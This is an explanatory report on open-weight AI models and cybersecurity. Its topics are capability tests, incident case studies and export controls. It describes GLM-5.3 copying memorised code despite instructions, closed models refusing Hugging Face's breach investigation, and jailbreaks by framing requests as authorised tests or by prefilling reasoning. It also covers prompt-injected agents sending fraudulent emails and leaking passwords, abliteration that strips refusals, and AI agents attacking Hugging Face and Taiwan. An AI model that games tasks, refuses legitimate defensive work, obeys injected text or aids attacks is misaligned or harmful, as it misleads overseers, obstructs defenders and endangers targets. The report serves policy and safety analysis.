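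Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the survey appeared. Taken literally, their answers imply that the yearly risk had therefore risen fivefold. The laboratory trial gives a reason to doubt this. It used models from about the same period and found no clear increase in the number of novices who finished. The virology test may be a poor measure of practical danger, or the added danger may come from people more skilled than the trial's participants.

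As with the 1918 genome, a few years without a disaster can't settle the matter. The estimates are useful mainly because they show which measures experts consider effective and make the experts' reasoning easier to criticise.

### Real attackers and real defenders

A good test score may overstate what a model could do against a real target. AISI's simulated networks have no staff to notice an intruder, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Models may also have memorised the answers. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that researchers had deliberately put into open source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had memorised in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It could compare the altered program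 with the original, which an attacker looking for an unknown flaw can't do.

Scores can also understate the danger. When Lyptus allowed GPT-5.3 Codex five times as much text to work with, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. A patient attacker can spend more than a tester, combine several models or take over when the model gets stuck. The testing company Vals found that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated attacks, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's best restricted cybersecurity model. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that each attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Whether criminals would use such a model depends on things Vals didn't test, such as what they can steal and how likely they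 are to be caught.

These studies include almost no defenders, so they can't test the defence claim directly. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI measured mainly what a model can do for an attacker or what it refuses. A direct test would give the same open-weight model to attackers and defenders, with ordinary organisations as the defenders, and count how many attacks succeeded. The low prices that help attackers would also help defenders, since a small company could afford to check its network every week. But the company would also have to fix the weaknesses it found. Papadatos points out that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

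## Open-weight models in use

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers seldom have to tell anyone what they use it for, so real use is much less well documented than testing. A break-in at the company Hugging Face and a US order against one of Anthropic's models, both since 2025, have given advocates of openness some of their best examples. The evidence on misuse is harder to interpret, partly because journalists often confuse open-weight models with the open source programs that control them.

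### Why weights are hard to read and repair

Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take almost 24,000 years and reveal very little, because a single parameter means nothing by itself. A refusal, for example, depends on many weights at once, and those weights also contribute to other behaviours.

Code reviewers can sometimes find a flaw by reasoning alone, and can read a proposed fix to see why it should work. People who examine a model mostly run it on many inputs, so they find only the faults that those inputs trigger. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 random requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Repairs are just as hard to verify. A developer usually corrects a model by training it further, which changes many weights slightly and may cause new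 faults, so the developer has to test it again.

Delivering the repair is even harder, because a downloaded model stays as it is until its owner replaces it, whereas Firefox can update itself. In early September 2026, the model card for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month. It also listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on smaller computers. The number of users may be much lower, since one company can download the same files many times, but Z.ai cannot reach all of them. If it published a corrected model, each owner would have to hear about it, download hundreds of gigabytes and repeat any changes they had made. Owners who had removed the safeguards would not want the correction.

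Some reports of faults in open-weight models get no response, though the maker of a closed model can ignore a warning too. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to respond as if it were running in a test environment, and the model then produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told Moonshot but got no reply, according to CBS News.

### What researchers do with the weights

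Researchers who have a model's weights can do experiments that are impossible through a chat window. They can record the activity inside the network, alter it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open-weight models in 2024. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and found that a single pattern largely controlled whether a model refused. The models answered harmful requests when the researchers suppressed the pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

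The result explained why trained refusals are so fragile, which nobody could have learned from the models' answers alone. It also led to abliteration, a way of editing the weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". People who wanted a model without refusals could use the discovery almost immediately, but developers still don't have a kind of refusal that reliably withstands abliteration.

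Other outsiders have found faults that matter to honest users. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by hiding malicious instructions in material they had to read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. The US government had a political interest in the result, and the commerce secretary used it to praise American AI. But anyone can download the same version of the DeepSeek model and repeat the test, whereas a closed model may change or disappear before anyone can check a published result.

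The security firm Irregular found a different fault in GLM-5.3. Its testers told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer, according to Help Net Security. A company that checked only the answers would have thought the model was performing well. Irregular advised users to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Monitoring the reasoning is easier for someone who runs the model privately, because some closed services show customers only a summary of it.

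Outsiders have found more faults in open-weight models than they have repaired. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Anyone could switch to the new version, but DeepSeek's own model and all the existing copies stayed the same. CAISI's evaluation later that year still found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

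It is uncertain how much safety research depends on open weights. The nearest thing to a count comes from Reuters. By September 2026, it had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures or rule-breaking by agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. These models are mostly open-weight, but researchers could have done many of the tests through a paid interface. The figure also leaves out studies that found nothing wrong.

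Independence from the developer may be as valuable to researchers as the weights themselves. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, who says that some closed developers offer special access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A developer that controls access can therefore influence which weaknesses outsiders look for. Researchers can study open-weight models without special access, though they may learn little about Claude from a fault they find in GLM-5.3.

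### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing AI models and data. In July 2026 an automated attacker broke into part of its systems. OpenAI later acknowledged that the attacker was a group of AI agents it had been testing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and investigated a break-in. The company already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, to determine what the attacker had actually reached and which passwords and access keys it had touched.

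They first sent the log to closed models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. AI agents based on the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model itself also let the company analyse the log without sending the stolen credentials in it to an outside provider.

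The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders when they most need help, and that open weights can solve the problem. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because a closed provider can make exceptions. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which, according to Martin in The Record, gives the company OpenAI's best models without the restrictive safety filters. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

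Trusted access has two drawbacks that a private copy avoids. A provider has to approve each organisation, so a victim that applies during an attack loses time and may be turned down. The victim also has to send its logs to another company. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and check in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

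Few organisations could follow this advice as easily as Hugging Face, which has its own AI engineers. GLM-5.2 is as large as GLM-5.3, so its weights take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, far more than an office computer can hold in memory. A small hospital would probably have to rent machines or hire a security firm that keeps a model ready.

Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Hugging Face's account supports the narrower conclusion that one skilled team investigated faster with an open-weight model than it expected to without one. The agents behind the attack ran on OpenAI's models, so the case can't show whether open weights help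 defenders more than attackers.

### Which models attackers have used

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a largely automated attack on an Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records. The AI agents also scanned the government's suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Between attacks they searched security research for techniques that suited their targets.

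Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that foreign attackers had targeted its agencies in July. The ministry found that the attackers combined manual work with AI agents (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep warned against exaggerating the agents' independence, because a capable person had still chosen the targets and set the goal.

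CyberScoop wrote that the attackers used open source AI models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which are programs that pass instructions to a model, run the commands it suggests and return the results. They work as easily with a closed model as with an open-weight one. Neither article names the model, so it is unclear whether the attackers used an open-weight one. Dream also found that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the work an authorised security test. Attackers with the weights could have removed the refusals instead, but might not have bothered if a false explanation was enough.

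In July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacking campaign that used models with public weights. A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai connected the agent Hermes to DeepSeek and gave it instructions through Telegram. The agent chose a product with a known flaw, downloaded published attack code and looked for vulnerable computers. When the first product proved a poor target, the agent compared ten product families and picked another. It narrowed 25,209 exposed systems in China to a sample of about 100 and found three running vulnerable versions, but those systems required a login and the attacks failed.

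The hacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 warned that the automated attacks had only narrowly failed, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. Even so, AI had mostly sped up the search for victims, and the hacker caused the confirmed damage using conventional methods.

The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service rather than downloading the model, so the company could in principle have seen and blocked the requests. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thought such controls had probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. The important difference here was how each company supervised its service, which a company can do whether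 or not it publishes the weights.

Other cases are just as easy to misread. In June 2025 Google found that malicious software from APT28, a Russian state hacking group, was using a language model to write commands as it ran. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, which has open weights, but the software reached it through Hugging Face's online service. Criminals sold a hacking tool called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's closed Gemini.

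| Case | Model | Where the model ran | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Taiwan, July 2026 | Not publicly named | Unknown | Taiwan's monitoring, and an archive of the agents' files |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | The agent accidentally put the hacker's files online |
| APT28's software, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face's service | Google studied the software |
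| Xanthorox | Gemini and other products | Commercial services | Google investigated the tool |

None of these cases clearly involved the misuse of a private copy of an open-weight model, which is what critics of openness fear most. Either attackers seldom used private copies, or they used them and nobody noticed.

#### Why raw counts mislead

The developer of a closed model can search its own records for suspicious requests, connect several accounts to one person and ban them. Anthropic did this when it stopped an espionage campaign in 2025, and again when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. It disclosed both cases, so each success added to the number of known cases of criminals misusing a closed model.

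A developer has no records of how a private copy of its model is used. Investigators learn about this use only if they obtain the attacker's computer or the attacker makes a mistake. In Zhuhai, the agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the hacker's tools, targets and session logs. The victim's records may not show which kind of model was used. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 of its attacker's actions and still could not tell whether the model behind them was open or closed.

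A count of published cases can't show which kind of model attackers prefer, because the detection rates are unknown. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and the developers detect 40 of them, while 500 use private copies of open-weight models and investigators find 10. The public record would then contain four times as many cases with closed models, although misuse of private copies was five times as common. A fairer sample would come from computers that police or security firms seized from attackers for other reasons, because the choice of model would not have affected the chance of discovery.

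Bans also fail to stop some people. A Lawfare article describes a hacker who met little resistance from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 after framing the requests the right way. It argues that the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on a private computer. If so, the open-weight model would give that attacker little new ability, but the developer would lose the chance to notice the misuse.

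### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled conditions. This was a compromise between immediate release and the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which restrict their strongest hacking models to registered organisations without promising to publish the models later.

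Z.ai also published a list of flaws that its models had found while working with Chinese security teams. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the total at 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Axios reports that some were in the core of Linux and that more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity, whereas SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 of them as medium to high. Z.ai also invited open source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code.

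The list is evidence that an open-weight developer can help defenders on a large scale, as Anthropic did when Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws. Repairs that partners finished during the two weeks would last, but any refusals that Z.ai added then were easy to remove. Kumari reports that developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the public model.

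#### Two models with the same general score

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, but that the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than intended. It also reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2.

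Both models have the same base, so the whole improvement came from further training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had weights that could become much better at hacking, although few people have the computing power and expertise to train them as Z.ai did. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed this potential. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure this kind of potential by training the model for hacking.

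General ability is also a poor guide to this danger. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 points on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, so a rule based on general scores would have treated them alike. In July, however, the American and British AI institutes found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. Officials who feared Kimi K3 as a hacking tool may have been premature, but GLM-5.3, a more dangerous model, followed about a month later.

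#### Anthropic's report

Anthropic tested the published model and released its findings on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious people could do. They also acknowledged that its cyber abilities could help defenders.

According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. It cooperated 64 per cent of the time when the researchers called the work an authorised security exercise, and 92 per cent when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. An abliterated copy always cooperated. On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration cut refusals from above 90 per cent to 3 and 2 per cent, with little effect on the model's general scientific ability.

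Anthropic also measured how much work the model saved an expert. In one session, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. A researcher spent less than an hour guiding it over a day. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash worked for eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, and turned two known flaws into an attack at a cost of $20.40. Such attacks once required scarce skill, though the people in these sessions were specialists who knew what to ask for.

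Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that Anthropic sells closed models, was preparing to go public, and would have found abliterated models easily on Hugging Face. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look for confirmation of its claims, and there is some for its claims about the model's abilities. CAISI reached broadly similar conclusions, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

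The comparison of safeguards is less informative. Fasano and colleagues found that the same techniques did not work on Claude with its safeguards on, but nobody outside Anthropic can abliterate a model without its weights, so part of that result follows from Claude being closed. The hacker in Lawfare's account had also talked an older Claude model into helping. Closed safeguards may have improved since then, but they have failed in practice as well as in tests.

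The attack on Taiwan and the campaign from Zhuhai both happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so they can't show whether its release led to more attacks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Testing that forecast will require records of attacks from after the release, and such records have detection problems.

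### The order against Claude Fable 5

Advocates of open weights often call closed models single points of failure, meaning that one decision can cut off everyone who depends on them. The US order of 12 June 2026 tested this claim by leading Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, three days earlier. Americans lost access too, although the order covered only foreigners.

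The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. About 100 security specialists signed a letter against it, complaining that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order, presenting the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 per cent.

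The events clearly support the claim about any single closed model. A company that had built its work around Fable 5 lost access to the model without warning, through no fault of its own. If Fable 5's weights had been public, people who had already downloaded them could have kept using it.

The loss was also limited. Customers could turn to other closed models, and Anthropic itself argued that the capability that prompted the restriction was widely available, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that was right, many customers had a reasonable substitute. The shutdown was temporary too, and Hugging Face was able to try Fable again by mid-July.

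A second closed supplier protects a customer against one company's failure, but less well against a government order that stops both. Suppose each supplier is unavailable on 1 per cent of days, for unrelated reasons. A customer who can use either has no service on only 0.01 per cent of days. If, on any day, an official order also has a 0.5 per cent chance of having stopped both, the risk of having no service is about fifty times as large. Anthropic warned that the June order set a precedent that could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". An open-weight model on the customer's own machines is a much better reserve against such orders, even if the customer normally uses a stronger model.

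The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June, Anthropic had argued that restricting one model would not remove the ability from the world, but in July it declined to sign the letter that defended open weights on similar grounds. Anthropic's best reply, given in the same article, is that it wanted to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and withdraw.

People who use open-weight models still depend on powerful organisations. Many use them through hosting companies, which a government can also order to stop offering them. Users who keep their own copies still rely on somebody else to train the next version. Hall cites a Mozilla report that found seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they are mostly developers who choose freely among models. Still,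 the figure suggests that open weights have moved some influence from American companies to a few Chinese ones. The Chinese companies need computing power that the United States is trying to restrict.
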